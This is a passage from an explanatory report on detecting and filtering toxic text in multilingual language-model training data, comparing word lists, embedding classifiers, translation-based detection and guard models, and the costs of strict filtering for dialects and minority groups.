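*Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024) found that detoxification transfers less reliably. Preference tuning in English again reduced toxicity in other languages, but training models instead on 95,000 non-toxic English comments from news websites increased toxicity. Clean examples alone were evidently not enough to suppress what the models had already learned.

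Detoxification generally transferred less well to languages with less text. For all the models except the Aya ones, toxicity fell more in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl (a moderate correlation of 0.4 to 0.6). *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) similarly found that transfer depended on a language's share of the pretraining data and on how similar its script was to that of the language used for detoxification.

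Detoxifying a model in English can also damage its output in other languages. After preference tuning, Llama 3.1 more often replied in the wrong language, and the Aya models wrote less fluently. In an example from Neplenbroek and colleagues, Llama 3.1 stopped being toxic in response to a German prompt but also stopped writing German. They measured toxicity only in text that was in the right language, so replies in the wrong language did not improve the toxicity scores. They still recommend detoxifying a model in the language people will use it in.

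Whether detoxification carries over to other languages also depends on the method. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) tested knowledge editing, which makes targeted changes to what a model has learned. Edits based on English examples mostly failed to protect models against the same attacks in other languages. One method worked better with Qwen2-7B, but another showed little transfer in any model or language tested.

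A developer who unknowingly trains on toxic text in a low-resource language therefore can't rely on English detoxification to repair the damage. The risk is hard to measure in languages such as Maltese or Wolof, because Perspective, the tool used by Li, Yong and Bach and by Neplenbroek and colleagues, does not cover them.

None of these experiments trained a model on machine-made toxic text in several languages and then measured its output in each. Doshi and colleagues' prediction is therefore still an inference, though it is probably correct for languages with good translation systems. It is less certain for other languages, because a model trained on poor translations may not learn the language well, including its insults.

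## How is toxic text detected in hundreds of languages?

Perspective, which produced many of the toxicity scores so far, covered only 17 languages when Jain and colleagues used it, so checking text in Wolof or Maltese requires another method. The options are a list of toxic words, a classifier that works on sentence embeddings, an English classifier applied to a translation, and a language model that classifies the text directly. Word lists and embedding classifiers cover the most languages, but the best evidence of their accuracy comes from only about 30 languages.

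### Word lists

The NLLB team started with an English list of toxic words and had professional translators adapt it to 200 languages. The translators worked from a form that gave each word's register, such as slang or formal speech, and the dictionary definition of its toxic sense. It had space for grammatical variants and for short phrases to replace words that are toxic only in some contexts. Translators could also suggest about 40 common insults with no direct English equivalent.

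Lists made this way are likely to cover American insults better than local ones. The NLLB team acknowledges this bias and adds that some translators may have forced a translation where their language had no equivalent. The team didn't ask for the deliberate misspellings that people use to get past filters.

The median list has 143 entries, the shortest 36 and the longest 6,078. The Czech list has 2,534 entries, largely because Czech words take many endings, so a longer list doesn't necessarily contain more distinct insults.

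ETOX, the detector that uses these lists, counts an entry only if it stands alone as a word. This rule fails in languages that don't put spaces between words. For a few of them, including Burmese and Chinese, the NLLB team used a program that splits text into common fragments, and matched entries against those instead. This didn't always help, and Costa-jussà and colleagues still had to leave 27 languages, including Burmese, out of their 2022 study of added toxicity.

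To measure accuracy, the NLLB team used the public set of English comments described earlier. They machine-translated the comments into the other languages and kept the English labels. They summarised the results with the F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

These are the results when one listed word was enough to flag a comment:

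| Language | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62.8% | 71.4% | 66.8 |
| French | 59.6% | 63.6% | 61.6 |
| Average of languages with good translations | 56.0% | 22.8% | 29.0 |
| Tossing a coin | 14.1% | 51.4% | 22.2 |

On average across languages, the list missed more than three quarters of the toxic comments. Some of these misses were due to translation errors. If the translation system left out an insult, the comment still counted as toxic, even though the insult was no longer there to match. The team tried to limit this problem by averaging only languages with fairly good translations, but they had no human-labelled comments in most languages to check against.

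Hindi, Kannada, Maithili, Telugu and Magahi had the lowest F1 scores in the sample of languages the team plotted, possibly because the program did not split their scripts into words properly. Doshi and colleagues used an extended version of the lists to filter web pages in Hindi and other Indian languages. If their program had the same problem, it may have missed a lot of toxic text.

When the source of a translation is available, a developer can also require a listed word in both the source and the translation. In French, this raised precision from 59.6% to 67.6% and lowered recall from 63.6% to 55.9%. This method is useful for finding toxicity inherited from the source, but by design it misses toxicity added in translation.

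### What native speakers found when they checked the lists

Costa-jussà and colleagues had linguists read every translation of a HolisticBias sentence that the word lists had flagged in eight output languages. Each linguist was a native speaker and decided whether the listed word was toxic in its context. The researchers also had people check a sample of the translations that the lists had not flagged:

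| Output language | Flagged | Wrongly flagged | Unflagged, checked | Missed variants of listed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 158 | 0 (0%) | 279 | 0 (0%) |
| Chinese, simplified | 49 | 29 (59.2%) | 280 | 0 (0%) |
| Chinese, traditional | 0 | – | 280 | 2 (0.7%) |
| French | 898 | 1 (0.1%) | 276 | 8 (2.9%) |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0 (0%) | 271 | 0 (0%) |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 427 (35.8%) | 273 | 0 (0%) |
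| Basque | 4,802 | 45 (0.9%) | 279 | 7 (2.5%) |
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 313 (5.9%) | 255 | 0 (0%) |

The researchers call the percentages of wrongly flagged sentences false positive rates, but these are shares of all flagged sentences, not of all clean sentences. Each equals 100% minus precision, so precision in simplified Chinese was only 40.8%. The study counts five languages with a rate below 1%, including traditional Chinese, in which the list flagged nothing.

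The excellent results in Spanish and Catalan may not carry over to ordinary text, because a single mistranslated description in HolisticBias can produce hundreds of correct flags. False alarms were common in the formal sentences of FLORES-200.

The check for missed toxicity was much narrower. The researchers drew up to 300 unflagged translations per language from the kinds of sentence most likely to go wrong. They told annotators to report a sentence only if it contained a variant of a listed word, such as a plural or verb form missing from the list.

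Suppose a list contains "idiot" but neither "idiots" nor "moron". An annotator would report "They are idiots", but not "He is a moron" or "It would be a pity if your house burned down". The low rates in the last column therefore show that the lists include most grammatical forms of their own words. They don't measure how many other insults the lists lack, or how often the lists miss threats, sarcasm or hatred expressed in polite words. Costa-jussà and colleagues set this limit because they thought judging whatever else annotators found toxic would go far beyond the scope of their study.

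These rates also don't measure recall, because they are shares of the unflagged sentences. If the French rate of 8 in 276 applied to all 472,093 unflagged translations, the list would have missed about 13,700 toxic sentences and caught 897, a recall of about 6%. Real recall on this dataset was probably much higher, since the sample came from the riskiest sentences. But when toxic text is rare, a detector can miss most of it even if nearly all the unflagged text is clean.

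### How much the lists miss

*MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024), a later dataset, gives a better idea of what the lists miss. It contains short recordings of speech in 30 languages, with 20,000 each in English and Spanish and 4,000 in each of the others. Annotators with native-level knowledge of each language labelled profanity, hate speech, pornographic language, and bullying or threats. They could mark a recording as toxic for a veiled threat or an aggressive tone, even if it contained no rude words.

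The researchers transcribed the recordings automatically and ran ETOX on the transcripts. They also trained a classifier, called MuTox, and compared the two. The MuTox figures below are for the version trained on all 30 languages and applied to transcripts. The researchers set its threshold so that its precision was at least 30% (10% in Swahili and Catalan), or equal to that of ETOX where ETOX did better:

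| Language | ETOX precision | ETOX recall | MuTox recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 31% | 67% |
| German | 43% | 36% | 99% |
| Finnish | 17% | 89% | 94% |
| Hindi | 6% | 1% | 79% |
| Swahili | 7% | 15% | 46% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Urdu | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Average | 17% | 35% | 58% |

ETOX flagged none of the toxic recordings in Mandarin or Urdu and missed 99% of those in Hindi. On average, about five in six of the recordings it flagged were clean.

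ETOX's recall might be even lower on recordings chosen at random. For most languages, the researchers used ETOX to select some of the recordings that people labelled, so toxic speech that ETOX could recognise was probably overrepresented. On the other hand, mistakes in the transcripts may have hidden some words on ETOX's list, which would have lowered its measured recall.

According to the MuTox study, ETOX caught more than 80% of profanities but performed poorly on hate speech and violent or bullying language. Its English word list also produced many false alarms by flagging mild insults such as "stupid" and "fool", which annotators often did not consider toxic. A developer could improve precision by removing these entries, but the list would still miss politely worded threats.

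### Classifiers on sentence embeddings

MuTox works with any language that its encoder can represent. The encoder, SONAR, converts a sentence into an embedding, and a small network of about 600,000 parameters turns the embedding into a toxicity score. At the time of the study, SONAR covered 57 languages in speech and 200 in text.

To test how well the classifier transfers to languages without labelled examples, the researchers trained a version on English and Spanish alone. On transcripts in the other languages, it caught 42% of toxic recordings on average at the thresholds described above. ETOX caught not much less, 35%, but raised more false alarms.

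Results for individual languages are less reliable. In Swahili, this version caught 64% of the toxic recordings in one test set and 6% in another. The two sets contained only 45 and 89 toxic recordings, and the researchers say large differences are unsurprising with so few examples.

MuTox and ETOX also tend to flag different text. The correlation between their results on transcripts was only 0.12. Running both might catch more toxic text than either alone, but it would also produce the false alarms of both.

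OmniTOX, the successor that Alastruey and colleagues used to measure added toxicity, replaces SONAR with OmniSONAR, an encoder for more than 1,600 languages. From the embedding $x$, a list of 1,024 numbers, the classifier calculates

$$u = \max(0,\, Ax + a)$$

$$v = \max(0,\, Bu + b)$$

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(c \cdot v + d))}$$

The first step combines the 1,024 numbers into 512, the second reduces those to 128, and the last produces a single number. The first two steps also replace negative numbers with zero, and the last puts its result between 0 and 1, so that $p$ can serve as the probability that the sentence is toxic. Training sets the weights $A$, $B$ and $c$ and the constants $a$, $b$ and $d$. The three steps have 524,800, 65,664 and 129 of these parameters, about 590,000 in total.

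Training takes only about five minutes on one graphics processor, once the encoder has produced the embeddings. The encoder itself stays fixed. Alastruey and colleagues used 60,194 labelled examples from the MuTox dataset, nearly 40% of them in English or Spanish. The other 28 languages had between 887 and 1,476 examples each. These are the results on separate test data:

| Classifier | Encoder | Languages in training | Mean ROC AUC | Lowest and highest language |
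|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuTox | SONAR | 30 | 0.798 | 0.645–0.949 |
| Original MuTox settings | OmniSONAR | 30 | 0.854 | 0.682–0.975 |
| Original MuTox settings | OmniSONAR | English and Spanish only | 0.821 | 0.623–0.974 |
| OmniTOX | OmniSONAR | 30 | 0.860 | 0.664–0.972 |

The new encoder accounts for most of the improvement, and the changes to the classifier added very little. With labelled data in only two languages, the new encoder gave a better average than MuTox did with data in 30. OmniTOX did better than MuTox in 28 of the 30 languages.

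But scores varied widely between languages around the average of 0.86. In the best language, a random toxic sentence scored higher than a random clean one 97% of the time, compared with 66% in the worst. Each of the 28 smaller languages had between 137 and 245 test sentences. In the larger MuTox test set, about a tenth of the sentences in these languages were toxic, so a language's OmniTOX result may be based on only about 20 toxic examples.

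Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated OmniTOX in the other 1,570 or more languages it is meant to serve. The version trained only on English and Spanish best indicates how it will perform there, because it had no labelled examples in the other test languages. Even 0.821 is probably too high an estimate, since most of those 28 are national languages with far more text than, say, Wolof. If the encoder was trained on little text in a language, its embeddings may not represent insults well.

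A second weakness is that OmniSONAR was not trained specifically to preserve differences in toxicity. An encoder that groups sentences by meaning may give similar numbers to an insult and to a polite remark with the same content. OmniTOX also judges one sentence at a time, so it can miss toxicity that depends on the previous sentence. Its training examples come from speech, whereas web documents are longer and often more formal.

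Developers already use similar classifiers on pretraining data, but in far fewer languages. For *Apertus* (2025), a multilingual language model, developers trained a separate toxicity classifier on embeddings for each of nine languages: Chinese, Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. They removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language. This avoids choosing a score threshold, but it removes the same share whether 1% or 10% of the documents are toxic.

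### Translating into English first

A developer can also translate a text into English and run an English detector on the result. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach in 17 languages, on text that people had written and labelled, and compared it with classifiers that read the original language. The paper called a classifier "in-distribution" if its training data came from the same source as the test data, and "out-of-distribution" otherwise. For example, a French classifier trained on social media posts is out-of-distribution when it reads comments on videos.

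The out-of-distribution comparison is more realistic for most languages, because developers seldom have labelled examples that match their own corpus. In this comparison, translation did better in 13 of 16 languages. These are the ROC AUC scores for some of them, along with Amharic, which had only an in-distribution classifier:

| Language | Original text, out-of-distribution | Translated into English | Original text, in-distribution |
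|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 | – |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| French | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Thai | 0.57 | 0.67 | – |
| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 | – |
| Hindi | 0.46 | 0.44 | – |
| Telugu | 0.43 | 0.49 | – |
| Malayalam | 0.38 | 0.45 | – |
| Amharic | – | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The count of 13 overstates the benefit of translation, because it includes four Indian languages (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) in which both methods scored below 0.5, which is worse than random guessing. Translation gave a useful improvement in the other nine. Neither method worked in Hindi or Hebrew.

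All the Indian test data came from one dataset, so its labels or its kind of text may partly explain the low scores. Even if all the labels had been accidentally reversed, the correct scores would be only 0.51 to 0.62. MuTox scored 0.84 on Hindi transcripts in its own test, which suggests that toxicity can be detected in Hindi, although MuTox had been trained on labelled Hindi examples from the same dataset.

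The comparison is also somewhat biased towards translation. For each language, Bell and colleagues reported the best combination of translation system and English classifier, and they had more combinations to choose from than classifiers for the original text. But translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when they used the same multilingual classifier for both methods, so this advantage doesn't explain the main result.

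Translation tended to help most in languages with more web text and better translation systems. Amharic didn't fit this pattern, with an exceptionally high score despite having the least web text of the 17 languages. Still, a developer can't count on translation in the languages where other detectors are weakest. Bell and colleagues warn that the method could widen the gap between languages with a lot of text and those with little.

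Translation can also remove the evidence that a text is toxic, as Facebook's translation did with the Burmese post about killing Muslims. Machine-translated training text carries a similar risk. If a system adds the French word *chatte* to a sentence, translating the sentence back into English may turn the word into the harmless "cat".

Language models can also refuse to translate abuse. If a model replies that it can't help with hateful content, the English classifier is given that polite reply instead of a translation and labels the original clean. Bell and colleagues used a separate program to count refusals by Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The refusal rate was much higher in Thai than in any other language. In eight languages, including Amharic, Tamil and Ukrainian, it was a fraction of a per cent.

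The researchers then trained the same model further on examples of translation, which reduced refusals in every language. In five languages, they checked by hand a sample of the responses that the program had flagged as refusals. Some were not refusals, and in Levantine Arabic only 40% of the flagged cases were real. The retrained model translated every sentence in the sample.

The extra training improved toxicity detection in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with a lot of text, but could make it worse in languages with little. So a model that refuses less often isn't necessarily a better translator for toxicity detection. Specialised translation systems such as NLLB-200 don't normally refuse, but Bell and colleagues usually got their best results with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

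### Language models as judges

A developer can also ask a language model whether a text is toxic, without translating it first. Bell and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 either the original text or an English translation. Llama was more accurate on the translations than on the originals in six of the seven languages with the least text. An ordinary English classifier applied to the translations was more accurate than Llama in six of the seven.

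This is good evidence against using a small general model as a judge in these languages, but larger models may do much better. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, some general and some trained as guard models to label a user's request or a chatbot's reply as safe or harmful. The tests covered seven Southeast Asian languages: Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese.

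The "general" part of their test consists of common safety topics from English datasets, which annotators rendered in each language by correcting machine translations. The "cultural" part concerns things that people should not do in a particular country. These are the scores for labelling chatbot replies, which are closer to training text than users' requests are:

| Model | General, English | General, Southeast Asian | Cultural, English | Cultural, Southeast Asian |
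|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 88.2 | 64.5 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 83.6 | 83.8 | 68.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84.1 | 71.3 | 63.2 | 45.5 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 92.1 | 86.8 | 67.1 | 64.8 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 88.1 | 77.2 | 60.9 | 53.6 |

The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision over all thresholds, and 100 is perfect. On general topics, Llama 3.1, the judge that Bell and colleagues used, scored nearly 13 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English. GPT-4o scored about two points lower, and Gemma 3 scored no lower.

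Across all 20 models, the average loss on replies was 5.7 points for general topics and 5.8 for cultural ones. Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores. The average losses cover only seven languages, so they are a poor guide to how the models would do in a language with much less text than any of the seven.

Cultural knowledge seems to be a bigger obstacle than language, since every model in the table scored far lower on cultural topics even in English. The size of the drop is uncertain, because this kind of score also depends on the share of harmful examples in a test. Annotators also disagreed more about cultural topics. For example, some Thai annotators might consider criticism of the royal family safe, while others might consider it unsafe. Tasawong and colleagues gave such cases a separate label, "sensitive", but counted sensitive replies as harmful when calculating the scores.

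Qwen3Guard, a multilingual guard model from the Chinese company Alibaba, handles disagreement differently, by offering two modes. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), strict mode counts controversial text as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe. This at least makes the choice visible to someone filtering a corpus.

### Guard models in low-resource languages

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about languages with little text. The researchers tested guard models and general models in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, using about a thousand requests per language.

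Grok 3, a language model from xAI, wrote English scenarios based on local conditions in each country, such as ethnic tensions or poor access to healthcare. It then wrote two harmless and two harmful requests for each scenario. Google's translation service translated these into the African languages, and annotators reviewed the translations. Three native speakers also judged whether each request was safe. Because harmless and harmful requests share a scenario, a detector can't succeed just by flagging sensitive topics.

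Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 score of 53.1% or less in the African languages. Random guessing would give about 50%, because about half the requests are harmful. Larger models weren't always better, since a version of Google's ShieldGemma with 9 billion parameters did better than one with 27 billion. General language models, both open and commercial, did better than the guard models overall.

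Azime and colleagues trained small guard models on their own African examples that did about as well as models up to 30 times their size. Labelled data in the right languages therefore seems to help more than extra parameters. The small models may compare less well on ordinary text, because their training and test requests came from the same process.

*AfriGuard* measures whether a model recognises harmful requests, which differs slightly from recognising toxic text. A polite request for help with fraud is harmful without being toxic, and a guard model's rules may class a rude joke as safe even if it is toxic. A developer who uses a guard model to filter a corpus should first check which kinds of text it flags.

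Other developers have tried to extend guard models without labelling data in every language. For *CREST* (2025), researchers divided 100 languages into groups and, from each group, chose one or two languages with plenty of text. They then trained a classifier on safety data machine-translated into these 13 languages. This method reaches many languages with little effort, but the translated examples probably contain few insults specific to the other 87 languages.

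*IndicGuard* (2026) takes a narrower approach, training a 4-billion-parameter model on ten Indian languages and English. Its developers report no false alarms on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. That is encouraging for Hindi and Gujarati, which are among the ten languages, but such questions are a small part of a web corpus.

Research on language models as judges has concentrated on languages with more text. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviewed 33 papers on judges for various tasks. Only eight of them studied a set of languages that was at least half low-resource, and six of those eight focused mainly on South Asia. Dan and colleagues add that language models used as toxicity detectors often give poorly calibrated scores, meaning that the texts they score at 80% may not be toxic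 80% of the time.

### Cost and coverage

The most capable detector may be too slow for a large corpus. *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes a collection of openly licensed and public-domain training text, compares the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with Celadon, a small toxicity classifier for nine languages. Llama took 3.4 hours to label 100,000 samples and Celadon took five minutes, with comparable accuracy.

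At those speeds, if each document counts as one sample, Celadon would need about 85 days to check the 2.44 billion documents of the NVIDIA and AI4Bharat corpus, and Llama would need about nine and a half years. A developer can divide the work among many machines, but the total computing stays the same. To save money, a developer can check everything with a smaller detector and send only uncertain cases to a larger model. However, toxic text that the smaller detector confidently labels clean then never reaches the larger model.

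The table compares the methods. The times in seconds come from the *Common Corpus* comparison and apply to samples, which may be longer than a sentence.

| Method | Languages | Cost per sentence | Evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list (ETOX) | 200 | Very low: a text search | Average precision of 17% and recall of 35% on speech transcripts in 30 languages | Misses toxicity without listed words, and works badly where words are hard to separate |
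| Embedding classifier (OmniTOX) | Over 1,600, of which 30 tested | Low to moderate: one pass through the encoder and a tiny classifier | Mean ROC AUC of 0.86, ranging from 0.664 to 0.972 | Unknown accuracy in over 1,570 languages |
| Translation followed by an English classifier | Those with a good translation system; 17 tested | High: a full translation, then a classifier (about 0.003 seconds for Celadon) | Better than out-of-distribution classifiers in 13 of 16 languages, but below 0.5 in six | Poor translations and refusals hide toxicity |
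| Language model as judge, or guard model | Varies by model; few tests in low-resource languages | High: about 0.12 seconds for Llama 3.1 | Small losses outside English for the best models, but nearly half the guard models close to guessing in ten African languages | Weak knowledge of local languages and customs |

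## Why does accidental toxicity survive filtering?

Some toxic text survives because detectors fail in particular languages or on particular kinds of insult. But even an accurate detector would miss many toxic sentences in a corpus of billions, and a stricter one would delete too much clean text.

### What an accurate detector would miss

Suppose a corpus has a billion sentences, 0.1% of them toxic, and a detector catches 90% of the toxic sentences and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Few detectors tested so far do this well outside English.

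| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Clean | 9,990,000 | 989,010,000 | 999,000,000 |

If the developer deletes every flagged sentence, 100,000 toxic sentences remain, and only about 8% of the deleted sentences were toxic. The filter is still useful because it reduces toxic text from one sentence in 1,000 to about one in 10,000.

A weaker detector does much worse. On machine-translated comments, the word lists from *No Language Left Behind* had an average recall of 22.8% and a false positive rate of 2.6%. At those rates, the lists would miss 772,000 toxic sentences in this corpus and flag about 26 million clean ones.

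Developers often delete whole documents, which makes false alarms more costly. If a detector wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean sentences and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one sentence in a clean document of $n$ sentences is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If a filter deletes every document that contains a flagged sentence, a detector with a 1% false positive rate per sentence would delete about 26% of clean 30-sentence documents, assuming its errors are independent.

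Real errors are not independent. An article about breast cancer may cause ten false alarms and one about football none. The share of documents lost would therefore probably be lower than 26%, but the losses would be concentrated in particular subjects.

The developer could instead delete only documents with at least two flagged sentences. In the same example, this would reduce the loss of clean documents from 26% to about 4%, but the filter would catch only about 23% of documents with exactly one toxic sentence.

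Document length also makes measurements of leftover toxicity hard to interpret. The compilers of C4, the English web dataset, removed every document that contained a word from a list. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an analysis of large text collections, reports toxicity in 0.01% of the remaining documents using a different word list. It reports toxicity in 5.75% using a classifier that checked each sentence separately and counted a document as toxic if any sentence was.

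The researchers suggest that the classifier may have caught subtleties that the compilers' list missed. This is plausible, but false alarms could also explain the result. A classifier that wrongly flagged one clean sentence in 500 would flag 5.8% of clean 30-sentence documents.

### Why word matching fails in some scripts

To find listed toxic words, a program first has to split a sentence into words. Costa-jussà and colleagues split the text at every character that does not belong to a word, such as a space or a comma. This did not separate the words properly in the 27 languages they left out of their study of added toxicity, which include Hindi, Gujarati, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Thai.

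Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese don't normally put spaces between words, but Hindi, Gujarati and most of the others do, so the problem in those languages must have a different cause. Costa-jussà and colleagues don't explain it, but it is probably the way computers classify characters.

In the Hindi script, a vowel that follows a consonant is usually a sign attached to that consonant. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, classifies these signs as marks, not letters. Some common text-processing tools don't count marks as part of a word, so they split the word at each mark. *Ullu*, the word for an owl or a fool, is उल्लू in Hindi script and contains two marks. These tools would split it into उल and ल, neither of which matches the full word on a list of toxic words.

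This mistake is easy to correct once someone notices it. For the version of the web collection OSCAR described in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022) counted marks as well as letters when they measured how much of a page consisted of letters.

Doshi and colleagues relied on the same lists, and 17 of the 22 Indian languages in their corpus are among the 27 that Costa-jussà and colleagues left out.

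Doshi and colleagues don't describe how they matched words, so they may have avoided the problem. For example, they could have split the text only at spaces. That works better in Hindi, but it misses an insult followed directly by a comma unless the program removes punctuation first. A developer can test for both failures by inserting listed words into ordinary sentences in each language and checking that the program finds them.

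### Insults that detectors miss

Even when the program separates words correctly, a list can miss toxic words because words change form. The Czech word *idiot* has at least ten forms, including *idiota*, *idiotem* and *idiotů*, and a program that looks for exact matches needs all of them on the list. The NLLB team advised translators to keep to frequently used forms, so some rarer ones are probably missing.

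Spelling causes similar gaps. People who type Hindi in Latin letters have no fixed spelling to follow, so *ullu* may also appear as *ulloo*. Even lists in Latin letters, such as those of Doshi and colleagues, can't easily include every spelling. Dan and colleagues note that classifiers also become less reliable when people mix languages or scripts, or disguise a word by changing its spelling. A newer version of Perspective processes individual characters instead of word fragments, which should make it less sensitive to spelling.

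Some abuse contains no rude words. "Go back to where you came from" can be hateful, but every word is ordinary. *ReSeTOX* (2023), a study on reducing toxicity in machine translation, calls the failure to detect such abuse a "huge shortcoming" of ETOX.

Other words are toxic only in some contexts. The NLLB team's example is "slag", which means a waste product of smelting but is also a British insult for a woman. A detector flags articles about steelmaking if its list includes the word and misses the insult if it doesn't. Costa-jussà and colleagues left out two more languages, Igbo and Pangasinan, because their lists had too many entries of this kind.

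The problem is common in English too. In the MuTox recordings, Costa-jussà and colleagues found 110 entries from the English list, but only 59 of them had a precision above 40%. Recordings containing slurs were usually toxic, but they made up only a small share of the toxic recordings. A developer who kept only the most reliable entries would therefore miss more toxic text.

Translating lists from English creates further gaps. For example, an English list has few or no caste-based insults, so a Hindi list made from it will probably lack them unless the translator adds some. The NLLB team limited such additions because unrestricted suggestions had produced too many unsuitable entries.

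More recent lists are also uneven. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025), an entry in a competition to rewrite toxic text, describes a collection of toxic words in 15 languages, with 133 entries for Hindi and 245 for Amharic but thousands for some other languages. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) searched the Apertus model's training data for harmful terms using a list that covers over 137 languages. The list's owners restrict access, so outsiders can't easily check what it would miss.

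Finding people to correct the lists can be hard. The NLLB team had many translators to choose from in widely used languages but few in smaller ones, where one person's background and opinions can shape the whole list. The team also notes that writing down toxic language may not be safe in every country, so they warned translators about the content and let them refuse the work.

A general quality filter does little to fill these gaps. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on English sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned well-known people. A quality filter that kept text resembling Wikipedia removed 15% of all the sentences but less than 10% of those that toxicity filters had flagged. Deleting 15% of the sentences at random would have removed more of the flagged ones.

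The toxicity filters disagreed with each other, as ETOX and MuTox did. Of the sentences that one classifier flagged, another flagged only 35.8%. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not have people check which flags were correct.

### Why developers should check both the source and the translation

Filtering English documents before translation cannot remove the toxicity that translation adds, which could easily exceed what the filter misses. In the hypothetical example, the filter left 100,000 toxic sentences, and translation would add about 600,000 more at the rough rate estimated for formal text.

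Checking only the translations isn't enough either, because detectors are usually weaker in the target language. An English classifier may flag a threat that a Maltese word list would miss in the translation.

Checking both the source and the translation also helps a developer find the cause of toxicity. If a detector flags only the translation, the translation system may have made an error, or the detector may have raised a false alarm. If detectors flag both, the toxicity probably came from the source, although the NLLB team warns that the translation may still be wrong.

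When a detector flags only the source, the translation may be harmless, as with the Burmese post that Facebook mistranslated, or the detector in the target language may have missed the toxicity. Checking the translation again is therefore safer than assuming it is clean.

However, checking both the source and the translation gives filters more chances to flag clean text. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean sentences and all errors were independent, 45% of clean 30-sentence documents would have at least one flag in either version. The real figure would probably be lower, since an article about anatomy, for example, is likely to cause false alarms in both languages. A false alarm in the source can also remove more text. If Idahl and colleagues had wrongly removed an English document before translating it, they would have lost it in all 36 target languages.

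### What stricter filters remove

A developer can catch more toxic text by lowering the score at which a document counts as toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested this in English. They used Perspective to remove documents from C4 at three thresholds, then trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on what was left. Each model wrote 25 continuations of each harmless prompt, and the researchers counted the prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5 on Perspective:

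| Documents removed | Share of documents kept | Harmless prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 28% |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 20% |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 17% |

The first filtering step removed 15% of the documents and reduced the toxicity rate by 16 percentage points, while the last removed another 35% of the original documents and reduced the rate by only three points. With the strictest filter, the model also predicted text only about as well as a model a third of its size.

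Very little of the removed text was likely to be toxic, because only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or higher. Longpre and colleagues used the same scoring tool, but their threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of C4. The two groups may have scored documents differently, so a developer should check how much text a threshold from another project removes before adopting it.

Some of the remaining toxicity in the table may also be false alarms. People judged far fewer of the detoxified models' high-scoring continuations to be toxic than Perspective did. For the model trained with the strictest filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Even stricter filtering might have lowered the Perspective scores without making the output less offensive to people.

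### Who loses text

False alarms affect some groups more than others. Welbl and colleagues' model predicted sentences about actresses and actors equally well before filtering. Filtering made it worse at both, especially at sentences about actresses. It also worsened the model's predictions of text about ethnic minorities more than its predictions of text about European Americans.

Filtering also widened a gap between dialects. The unfiltered model was already worse at predicting tweets in African American English than tweets in White-aligned English, the researchers' term for English associated with white Americans. A model that predicts a dialect poorly is likely to understand and write it less well.

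Word lists can have an even larger effect. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4's word list, which was originally meant to keep certain words out of a search engine's suggestions. The researchers used a program to guess each document's dialect and found that the list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

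The program was trained on tweets, so it may have misjudged some web pages. The word list also explains only part of the shortage of African American English, which makes up 0.07% of the finished C4. Judging by the removal rates, it would have made up only about 0.11% without the list.

Much of the deleted text was not what the compilers wanted to remove. In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual, while others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The researchers also read 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Of those that mentioned "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual, as were 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian". Most of these documents therefore contained the kind of material the list was meant to catch, but the list also removed articles on subjects such as same-sex marriage.

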